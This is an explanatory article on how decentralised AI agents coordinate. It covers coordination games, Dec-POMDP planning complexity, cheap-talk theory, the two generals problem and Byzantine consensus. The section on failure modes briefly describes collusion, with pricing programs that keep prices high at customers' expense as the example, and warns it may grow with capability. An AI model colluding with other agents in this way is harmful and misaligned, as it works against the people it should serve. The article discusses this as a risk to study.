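# How decentralised AI agents coordinate by communicating, synchronising and predicting each other

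## The coordination problem and three ways to solve it without a central controller

Decentralised agents each choose their own actions from their own information, with no controller deciding for all of them. Examples include self-driving cars from rival makers, two robots pushing one box, and software assistants that arrange meetings for different people. Even when each agent is competent and all of them want the same result, they can fail as a group by blocking each other, doing the same job twice, or choosing incompatible plans. Research on how to prevent these failures comes from game theory, distributed computing and machine learning.

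Two cars approach each other on a road with no markings. Each driver can keep to their own left or their own right. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely. If one keeps left and the other right, they meet head-on. Write 1 for a safe pass and 0 for a crash, with the first driver's payoff listed first:

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
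| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on this game in 1969, and *Convention for One* (2026), a paper in the same tradition, still takes it as the basic case. The game has two obvious solutions, and both are Nash equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) defines a Nash equilibrium as an assignment of strategies to players from which no player can gain by deviating alone. If both drivers keep left, a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. The same holds if both keep right. In a third, much worse equilibrium, each driver tosses a private coin to choose a side. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because either side earns 1/2 on average against a partner who keeps left half the time, but half of all meetings end in a crash.

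The payoffs are the same whether both drivers keep left or both keep right. A group that has settled on one side has a convention, meaning one of several equally workable patterns of behaviour. A driver who learned in Britain and one who learned in France each score 1 against everybody at home, but if they meet on the unmarked road and keep their habits, they score 0. No driving test in either country would have revealed the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Shared goals provide no such guarantee. Hammond and colleagues produced the same kind of failure with two language models fine-tuned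 on different countries' driving rules.

### Common interests and mixed motives

The two drivers are in a common-interest setting, which means they rank the possible outcomes identically. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who each want the same prize have symmetric goals, but no common interest if only one of them can win it. They would have a common interest if they were on a team that won or lost the prize together. Miscoordination is when agents fail to reach a goal they all share.

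In a mixed-motive setting, interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. This game also has two equilibria in which the drivers make definite choices, and in each of them one driver goes straight while the other swerves. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but here each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

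Real traffic falls between the two games. Two autonomous cars on the same road might each gain a few seconds from a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but a collision would be so much worse for both that Hammond and colleagues treat the cars' goals as approximately identical. A common-interest model is often a fair approximation in this way, but not when the private gain is large enough to justify the risk.

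### A model for agents that see only part of the situation

The driving game has one move and no hidden facts. Most tasks take many steps, and each agent sees only part of what is going on. The standard model of a team in that position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it in full, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it as the general statement of the cooperative learning problem. Notation varies a little from paper to paper, but the parts are these:

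- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set S of states, each a full description of the situation;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions; one action from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- for each agent i, a set Ωᵢ of possible observations, and a function O(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′) giving the probability that the agents receive those observations;
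- a reward R(s, a), one number for the whole team;
- a horizon (the number of steps), or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In a Dec-POMDP, agent i's policy πᵢ can use only agent i's own history. The team's joint policy is the collection (π₁, …, πₙ), and the best one maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The setting is common-interest because the agents share a single reward, and decentralised because each agent acts only on its own history. The basic model has no communication channel, so agents "cannot explicitly share information" (*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, 2026). A designer who wants messages has to add them as actions that one agent takes and another observes.

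Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in the worst case, but very small cases can be solved by hand. In one such case, two robots share a room and have to carry crates that neither can lift alone. Robot 1 sees only the left half of the room, and robot 2 sees only the right half. Each half holds a crate with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Each robot drives to one half, and the team earns 1 if both arrive in the same half and find a crate there, and 0 otherwise. The problem has four states, and each robot has two actions and two possible observations.

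A controller with access to both cameras would send the robots to a crate whenever there was one, and would earn 3/4 on average. On their own, the robots can earn at most 1/2. Each has four possible policies (always left, always right, left only on seeing a crate, right only on seeing a crate), and none of the sixteen joint policies does better. One way to earn 1/2 is to send both robots left every time. Another is to have each robot stay in its own half if it sees a crate there and cross over if it does not. This works when exactly one half holds a crate, but when both do, each robot waits beside its own crate without a partner.

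The missing quarter comes from the robots' separate views, and one bit of communication recovers all of it. If robot 1 reports whether the left half holds a crate, both robots can go left when it does and right when it doesn't, which brings the team back to 3/4.

The robots can also lose out in the same way as the British and French drivers. Five of the sixteen joint policies tie for best, but if one robot always goes left and the other always goes right, they earn nothing. Better cameras would not prevent this. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier studied teams whose members all have the same information, and even they need to coordinate their policies. For example, two robots that both see the whole room, with a crate in each half, still have to pick the same crate.

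A designer who builds both robots can prevent the mismatch by working out the two policies together and installing one in each robot. Learning systems often do something similar. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents learn using global information and then act on local information alone. These agents are decentralised when they act, but they have a common origin, and coordination is harder without one.

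### Why designers do without a central controller

In the model, a central controller that receives every agent's observations could imitate the agents acting separately, so it never does worse than they do, and the reasons for not using one are practical.

Separate ownership often rules out a central controller. Cars on a public road belong to different people and run different companies' software, and no maker will take steering commands from a competitor's server. Delay is another obstacle, because a car that has to brake cannot wait for a distant computer to reply. *Merging model-based control* also warns that limited bandwidth or latency constrains communication between agents. Privacy can be a further obstacle. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes settings where the group tries to raise its average reward but each agent has its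 own reward function, which may be confidential. A central optimiser would normally need access to all of those functions.

One reason to decentralise is scale. As Du and colleagues note, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million at every step, whereas ten separate agents choose among five each. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the Dec-POMDP as a way to make planning scale, though decentralising also has drawbacks, as the title indicates. Finally, if a central controller breaks, everything stops, whereas a group of separate agents may carry on after losing one. Hammond and colleagues give this robustness as a reason to use several agents even when they all work for the same owner. Another reason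 they give is that some jobs have parts that must be done in different places at once.

These reasons are stronger in some settings than in others. One company with a good network and a dozen robots might reasonably keep a central controller. On a public road, where the vehicles belong to strangers, ownership and delay rule out a central controller, however well it performs in the model.

### Announcing, sharing a rule, and predicting

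Back on the unmarked road, the drivers have three ways to avoid the crash.

One driver can announce a side. If the first driver radios "I am keeping left" and the second hears it in time, the second does best to keep left, and the first then has no reason to do otherwise. Hammond and colleagues give this as the general method for agents with the same preferences who can talk: one announces an intended action and the rest follow, since the leader gains nothing by lying and the followers gain nothing by deviating. The drivers need shared meanings as well as a working channel. The cars face each other, so "left" could mean the speaker's left or the listener's, and a listener who picks the wrong one will steer into a crash. *Convention for One* makes the point with a signalling game, in which a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals to a receiver, who must choose the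 matching act. Either signal can stand for either state, so long as both players use the same code, so settling on a code is itself a coordination problem that must be solved before talking can solve another. Dafoe and colleagues put the need for shared meanings more strongly, writing that with no common ground "all signals will be meaningless".

The drivers can instead follow a common rule or signal. This is the simplest form of synchronisation, which means bringing agents' decisions, shared data or timing into agreement. The rule can be a law that everyone keeps left, or it can be "watch the light by the road, keep left on green and right on red", which requires no fixed side. Drivers who choose sides by tossing private coins crash half the time, but they never crash if they both follow one coin that both can see. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts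 on a shared signal and has no reason to deviate from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights at a junction as an example, and shows that a shared signal can also settle mildly conflicting interests fairly. Two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants get an average payoff of 2/3 each in the equilibrium where they randomise separately, and 3/2 each if a single coin toss sends both to the same place. Both agents must have adopted the same procedure, see the same signal and expect the other to comply. The British and French drivers crashed because they followed different rules, although each followed their own faithfully.

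The remaining option is to predict what the other agent will do, which AI researchers call opponent modelling even when the other agent is a partner. A driver who sees a French number plate on the other car, or notices it drifting to one side, can estimate the probability p that it will keep left. The best reply is to keep left if p is above 1/2 and right if it is below, and the expected payoff is the larger of p and 1 − p. A driver with no information (p = 1/2) does no better than a coin toss, and better estimates make a crash less likely. Prediction needs no communication channel or prior agreement, but it does need a good model of the partner, who may be modelling too. Suppose the British driver expects the French one to keep right and so moves right, while the French driver, by the same reasoning, moves left. They crash even though each correctly predicted the other's habits. An adequate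 model therefore has to cover what the partner predicts as well as what the partner usually does. Dafoe and colleagues observe that Nash equilibrium assumes this, because each strategy in an equilibrium is a best reply to a correct prediction of the others' strategies.

In practice the three methods overlap. Messages depend on conventions of meaning, and a convention lasts because people predict that others will keep it. Hammond and colleagues recommend conventions where communication is infeasible or insufficient, and models of other agents especially where little or no communication is possible. All three methods are less reliable when agents' interests partly conflict. In the game of Chicken, for example, one driver can announce "I am going straight" and the other can pretend not to have heard.

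### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which set the earlier agenda for this field, grouped the abilities that agents need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and urged researchers to give more attention to mixed motives. Hammond and colleagues start from the ways groups of agents fail, and sort these by what the agents want and by whether anyone outside the group wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. It includes any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off, so overfishing a lake counts as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at customers' expense.

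Hammond and colleagues expect progress in AI to affect these failures differently. They think miscoordination will tend to ease as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it may still present risks in the near term. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from a tension between the agents' goals and the outcome people want, and more capable agents may pursue their own goals more effectively. Hammond and colleagues do not treat this as inevitable, and they note that AI could also help settle disputes by finding compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator.

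The argument about miscoordination is plausible wherever agents can talk, because one can easily announce its choice and the others can follow. Hammond and colleagues make exceptions for split-second decisions and for cases where cost, complexity, delay or privacy limits communication. The driving game suggests why those exceptions could persist. Left and right are equally good, so being better at driving doesn't help an agent predict which side a stranger will choose. A more capable agent does better only if its abilities give it a way to communicate, a rule that the stranger also follows, or a better prediction of the stranger's choice.

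## What has been proved about coordinating by messages

In the crate problem, one bit from robot 1 raised the team's average reward from 1/2 to 3/4. Free messages can also make planning much easier. Whether an agent should believe the messages it receives is a separate question, and most of the answers come from economics.

### Planning with and without messages

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. Four classes matter here:

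- **P**: the time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the length.
- **NP**: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer.
- **PSPACE**: the memory grows no faster than a polynomial, though the time may grow exponentially.
- **NEXP**: a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.

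A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

Planning for a team can be posed as a yes-or-no question: given a Dec-POMDP, a number of steps T and a target K, does some joint policy earn an expected total reward of at least K? With one agent, the problem is P-complete if the agent sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents with partial views, the problem is NEXP-complete, provided T is smaller than the number of states. P and NEXP are provably different, so no algorithm can answer the question for these teams in polynomial time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

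Counting policies shows where the second exponential comes from. In the one-step crate problem, each robot had four policies. If the task lasted ten steps, with two possible observations at each step, a robot could have any of 2,046 histories, and its policy would have to name an action for every one. With two possible actions, each robot would have 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. A lone agent has just as many possible policies, but it can summarise its history as a probability for each possible state and use those probabilities to choose its actions. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that teams generally have no such summary. Each robot has to allow for what its partner may have seen, as well as for where the crates are.

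Bernstein and colleagues' proof depends on agents that cannot tell each other what they have seen. It starts from the puzzle of deciding whether an n-by-n grid can be covered with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may sit next to each other. A few digits can specify an enormous grid, and the puzzle is NEXP-complete. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random, shows one to each agent, and asks each for a tile. The team scores 0 if the two answers are consistent with a legal tiling and −1 if they are not. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be sure of scoring 0 only if both policies contain the same complete, legal tiling. Deciding whether the team can average 0 is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit together, rather than a complete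 tiling.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model. At each step, every agent observes, sends a message, hears the others' messages and then acts. They proved that when messages are free, no communication policy beats telling everyone everything. Suppose a team does well with some other policy, such as staying quiet or even lying. Agents that share all their observations can each work out what messages that policy would have produced, and then act just as the other team would have acted. Full sharing thus does at least as well, and it turns the team into a single decision-maker with many sensors and many hands. The planning problem becomes that of a lone agent:

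| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents' views together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, their views leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Free messages make the largest difference in problems like that of the crate robots, whose combined views reveal the whole room. But making a problem easier to solve doesn't necessarily improve the team's performance. Pynadath and Tambe note that disconnecting every sensor would reduce the complexity of a team's problem from NEXP to NP, and would probably lower the team's reward too. Even the P-complete cases can be impractical to solve, because the time needed is polynomial in the number of states, which may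 be huge.

These are also worst-case results, and some teams face easier planning problems even without communicating. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) covers agents whose combined observations reveal the state, and whose movements and sensors do not affect one another. Planning for them is only NP-complete. If the only restriction is that the team has a goal to reach, the problem remains NEXP-complete.

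In many teams, the agents share some information and keep the rest private, perhaps because reports arrive one step late. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) analyses such teams by imagining a coordinator that knows only the information all the agents share. Because it can't see what each robot sees, the coordinator issues rules such as "go left if you see a crate", which the robot applies to its private view. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, since every agent can do the coordinator's calculation using the shared information. Searching over rules is harder than searching over single actions, though, because the number of rules grows quickly with the amount of private information.

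### When a message is worth its price

Sending a message may use battery power, bandwidth or time. Suppose each message lowers the crate team's score by c. If robot 1 reports on the left half every time, the team averages 3/4 − c, which beats the silent team's 1/2 only when c is below 1/4. The robots can do better by agreeing in advance that silence means "there is a crate here, come left". Robot 1 then speaks only when the left half is empty, which is half the time, so the team averages 3/4 − c/2 and beats the silent team for any c below 1/2. This improvement depends on a reliable channel, since robot 2 would take a lost message to mean that there is a crate on the left.

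Deciding when to communicate is thus part of the planning problem, which Pynadath and Tambe found to be NEXP-complete again when there is a general penalty per message. Practical systems use rules of thumb. Under one rule that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, an agent that learns the team has reached its goal announces it at once. Under another, called STEAM, the agent announces it only if τ·C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, C_mt is the loss if they carry on regardless, and C_c is the penalty for sending the message. An agent can check that inequality almost instantly. Pynadath and Tambe also derived an exact comparison between announcing the goal at that moment and never announcing it. This comparison sums over every possible sequence of states and observations, so the work grows like (number of states × number of joint observations)ᵀ, where T is the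 number of steps. With four states, four joint observations and ten steps, that is about a trillion terms. In a significant range of settings, agents using STEAM send more messages than the exact comparison justifies.

### Why an announcement solves a common-interest game

Even robots that share every observation can have two equally good crates to choose between, and one robot can settle the choice by saying which crate it is going to. Such a statement is cheap talk, meaning a message that does not reduce the sender's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

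Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe a message. A message is self-committing if, once it is believed, the speaker has a reason to do what it says. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. In their example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together. Meeting at any of three good restaurants is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at a poor one is worth 1. Susan says she is going to one of the good restaurants. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, and the message is self-committing. If she were going elsewhere, she would not want him to believe it, so it is also self-signalling.

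In a common-interest game, where both agents receive the same payoff, honest announcements always pass the second test. If the speaker truthfully announces its planned action, the listener picks the action that gives them both the highest payoff. A lie cannot raise the speaker's payoff, because the listener already responds to the truth in the best way for both. The listener loses by ignoring a true announcement. The speaker therefore chooses the action with the highest achievable payoff and announces it, and the pair reaches the best outcome in the game. Reports about facts work in the same way. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, that whenever the two sides' interests coincide, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

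Farrell and Rabin prefer talk to convention for this reason. Susan and Roberto may both know that people in their town meet at the station by default, but following that convention gives them a payoff of 1 each instead of 3.

The argument assumes that one agent speaks and the other listens. If both announce at once, they may name different places and fail to coordinate. Identical agents are especially prone to this. Sudhakara and Nayyar consider two agents that run the same program, exchange no messages, and incur a penalty of 1 whenever they choose the same action. Any fixed choice incurs the penalty every time, whereas tossing private coins lowers the average to 1/2. Repetition helps further when agents can talk. If two drivers keep announcing random sides until they match, the chance that they still disagree after five rounds is 1/32. When agents prefer different outcomes, each may hold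 out for its favourite, and Farrell and Rabin concede that a rigid convention may then work better than talk.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that a self-committing announcement may still deserve no belief. His case is a version of the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin retell. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them, while a hunter can catch rabbits alone and does slightly better without competition:

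| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunter: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. Suppose the first hunter says "I will hunt stag". The message is self-committing, because if the second hunter believes it and hunts stag, the first gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting rabbits. It is not self-signalling, because a first hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the second to hunt stag, which raises the first hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the message carries no information, since the first hunter would send it under either plan. A second hunter who wrongly believes it gets 0 from hunting stag instead of 7 from hunting rabbits. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns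 9p on average and hunting rabbits earns 7 + p, so a hunter should choose stag only if p is above 7/8.

The stag hunt is a mixed-motive game because both hunters like hunting stag together best, but their interests conflict when only one of them hunts stag. If they pooled the catch and split it evenly, a mismatch would give each of them 4, and a hunter planning to hunt rabbits would want the partner to hunt rabbits too. The announcement would then be self-signalling, and the objection would disappear. A designer who gives a team one shared reward removes the objection in the same way.

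Farrell and Rabin thought the argument had merit but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In the version with payoffs ten times those in the table, one player sent a written message and then both chose. Both hunted stag in 77 of 90 pairings, against 17% without messages. In a related version, the sender had to choose before writing the message, and players behaved more like those without messages. Farrell had suggested that the order would matter, because a sender who has already chosen rabbits can only decide whether to mislead. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages. They signalled stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time. The evidence counts against Aumann's claim as a prediction about people, but it does not show how agents trained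 purely to maximise reward would behave.

### How a small conflict of interest blurs a message

In the stag hunt, a message is either believed or not, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that messages can also be partly informative. Suppose an agent knows what share θ of a shared machine's time its job needs. A scheduler, which considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, chooses the share a that the agent gets. The scheduler wants a to equal θ, and its loss is (a − θ)². The agent wants b more than θ, so its loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is positive and known to both.

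Exact reports cannot survive. If the scheduler took them at face value, the agent would ask for θ + b. If the scheduler then subtracted b, the agent would add 2b, and so on. Vague reports can survive, because a vague report offers no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the agent says only which of N intervals contains θ, with cut-points 0 = θ₀ < θ₁ < … < θ_N = 1. The scheduler's best reply is the midpoint of the interval it hears. An agent exactly at the cut-point θₙ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, which means that its ideal share, θₙ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

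θₙ + b = ½ · [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. If the first has length w, the N lengths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

If b = 1/20, three messages give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four give 1.2, which is above it. With three messages, w = (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the intervals have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The cut-points are 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.13 and 0.47. The agent can in effect say "small", "medium" or "large", and the scheduler allots about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 in response. "Large" covers more than half the range because the agent has an incentive to overstate, so high claims have to be vague to be believable.

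The same formulas show the information draining away as b grows:

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut-points | Scheduler's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 1/4, the agent does no better by sending a message than by staying silent. Its average loss equals the scheduler's plus b², so vague messages hurt both. At b = 1/20, an agent that could commit to telling the truth would cut its average loss from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

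Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium has this interval form under much broader assumptions about preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them without changing the theorem. Changes to the set-up can make talk more informative. If θ can take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the smallest possible exaggeration is 1/4, and an agent with a bias of 1/8 or less will report exactly. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer chooses, as long as there is a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message. *Noisy talk* reports that adding a small amount of random error to the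 channel can raise welfare at almost every level of bias.

### Messages that everyone ignores

Even at b = 1/20, where three messages are possible, the game has another equilibrium in which messages carry no information. The scheduler ignores the agent's reports and always allots 1/2. Knowing this, the agent has no reason to make its reports depend on θ, so the scheduler is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one, including games with no conflict. If robot 2 ignores robot 1's signals and robot 1 sends them at random, neither can gain by changing alone, and the crate team stays at 1/2.

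Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. A listener who hears "I have a crate" starts from the usual meaning of the words and then considers whether the speaker might want to mislead. This reasoning rules out babbling between two agents that both understand English, but it doesn't apply to agents that start out babbling in arbitrary signals and have to learn what they mean.

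### What the proofs assume

Farrell and Rabin call the assumption of shared meanings the rich-language assumption, under which a listener may doubt a message but always understands it. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) formalises this by treating the language as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a substantial assumption for software agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents may have different interfaces to the same tools but must still attach the same meaning to a message about them. In unfamiliar situations, agents may not even realise there is something to coordinate.

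Pynadath and Tambe's results also require a channel that delivers every message instantly and correctly, and every agent must know that it does. If messages can be lost, an agent no longer knows what its partner has received, which is a central difficulty in proofs about reaching agreement.

Finally, the agents have to be able to work out what to do. Following an announcement in the driving game takes one comparison, but planning can be PSPACE-complete even when messages are free, and the scheduler has to know b before it can interpret "large". However, agents that reason less well than the theory assumes do not always do worse. With b = 1/20, a naive scheduler that granted every request would overshoot by at most 1/20, for an average loss of no more than 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of its loss in the best equilibrium, where it reasons correctly about the agent's motives.

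## What has been proved about reaching agreement and acting in step

Two agents that want the same thing and have only one decision to make may still be unable to act together if their messages can get lost. The standard example is the two generals problem, which Jim Gray put into its usual form in 1978.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Two divisions of an army, each led by a general, camp on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. If both attack at the same moment they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not yet agreed on a plan, and they can communicate only by messenger. The messenger takes an hour to cross the valley and may never arrive. Neither general will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

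General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether the message arrived, and B will not attack without it, so A waits for an acknowledgement before attacking. B sends one but cannot tell whether it arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore waits for A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on without end.

A cleverer exchange would not help. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a proof that covers every possible protocol, meaning every set of rules for what to send and when to attack:

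1. Suppose a protocol sometimes leads to an attack and never lets one general attack alone. Of all the ways an attack can come about, take the one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. That number cannot be zero, because B would then know nothing of the plan.
3. Consider the last message delivered. Its sender never learns whether it arrived, and so attacks either way.
4. The protocol never lets one general attack alone, so the intended receiver must also attack either way.
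5. The generals would therefore still attack if that message had gone missing. That is an attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts step 1.

The only protocol under which a general never attacks alone is one under which neither ever attacks. They can't attack even on a night when every messenger gets through, because they have to allow for the nights when one does not. Halpern and Moses prove that even if the attacks need not be simultaneous, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

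### Common knowledge, and what systems settle for instead

Each delivered message adds to what the generals know. After the first, B knows the plan. After the acknowledgement, A knows that B knows, and after the next message B knows that A knows that B knows. More messages can add any finite number of levels, but a guaranteed joint attack requires the attack to be common knowledge, which means that all of the infinitely many levels hold at once.

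Halpern and Moses prove that where delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them. With a shared clock, it can still become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. If the generals had met beforehand and agreed to attack at dawn on Tuesday, they would need no messenger, but they cannot respond together to news that reaches only one of them.

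Even a perfectly reliable channel doesn't guarantee common knowledge. Suppose that a message from robot 1 to robot 2 always arrives, either at once or after exactly one second, but doesn't say when it was sent. Robot 1 has to wait one second to be sure that robot 2 has the message. Robot 2 doesn't know when that second began, and each further level of "robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows" takes another second, so the robots never reach common knowledge that the message has arrived. If they share a clock and robot 1 writes the sending time on the message, they reach it one second after that time.

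Timing in real systems is always somewhat uncertain, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, such systems can never gain common knowledge. Computers can still coordinate because most tasks need less. It may be enough for all agents to act within a few milliseconds of one another, at a set time on their own clocks, or eventually. When messages can be lost, designers usually settle for a high probability of coordination. Suppose A sends ten messengers to B, and the enemy catches each one independently with probability 1/2. If A attacks regardless and B attacks when at least one messenger arrives, the probability that A attacks alone is 1 in 1,024.

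That calculation assumes messengers are lost at random. The odds are much worse if an enemy chooses which ones get through. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a protocol by Varghese and Lynch for this case. The generals exchange messages for R rounds. At the start, one of them secretly picks a whole number k between 1 and R and includes it in every message. Each general counts how many levels of "everyone knows" they have reached, and attacks if the count is at least k. The two counts never differ by more than one, so one general can attack alone only if k equals the higher count. An enemy who cannot read the messages can make this happen with probability at most 1/R, so reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no protocol can do better, which closed a small gap between 1/R and the older limit of 1/(R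 + 1).

### Consensus, safety and liveness

The generals face a special case of consensus, in which each agent starts with a value and the group has to settle on one. Definitions vary in detail, but a consensus protocol has to meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** no two correctly working agents decide on different values.
- **Validity:** if all agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.
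- **Termination:** every correctly working agent eventually decides.

Without validity, agents could ignore what they started with and always answer 0.

Agreement and validity are safety conditions, which require that nothing wrong is ever decided, while termination is a liveness condition, which requires that something is eventually decided. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), point out that a safety violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. A liveness failure has no such moment, because a decision might still come. Either kind of condition is easy to meet alone. Agents that never decide meet the safety conditions, and agents that each immediately decide on their own starting value always terminate.

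### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, through fault or malice, and can tell different agents different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that three computers cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is Byzantine, though engineers had generally assumed they could. The same researchers retold the result as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982).

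A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing as each other, and they must obey the commander if the commander is loyal. Suppose lieutenant 1 is loyal and hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which, and has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who heard "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by giving them different orders.

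The same limit applies to larger groups. If a protocol worked for 3B agents when B of them were Byzantine, each of three generals could simulate B agents. A single traitorous general would then control only B agents, so the protocol would still work, and three generals could tolerate one traitor. They cannot, so consensus among N agents, B of them Byzantine, requires N ≥ 3B + 1.

Four agents, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The lieutenants tell each other what order they received from the commander, and each follows the majority of the three reports he then has, including his own. If one lieutenant is the traitor, two of the three reports each loyal lieutenant has are true, so both follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

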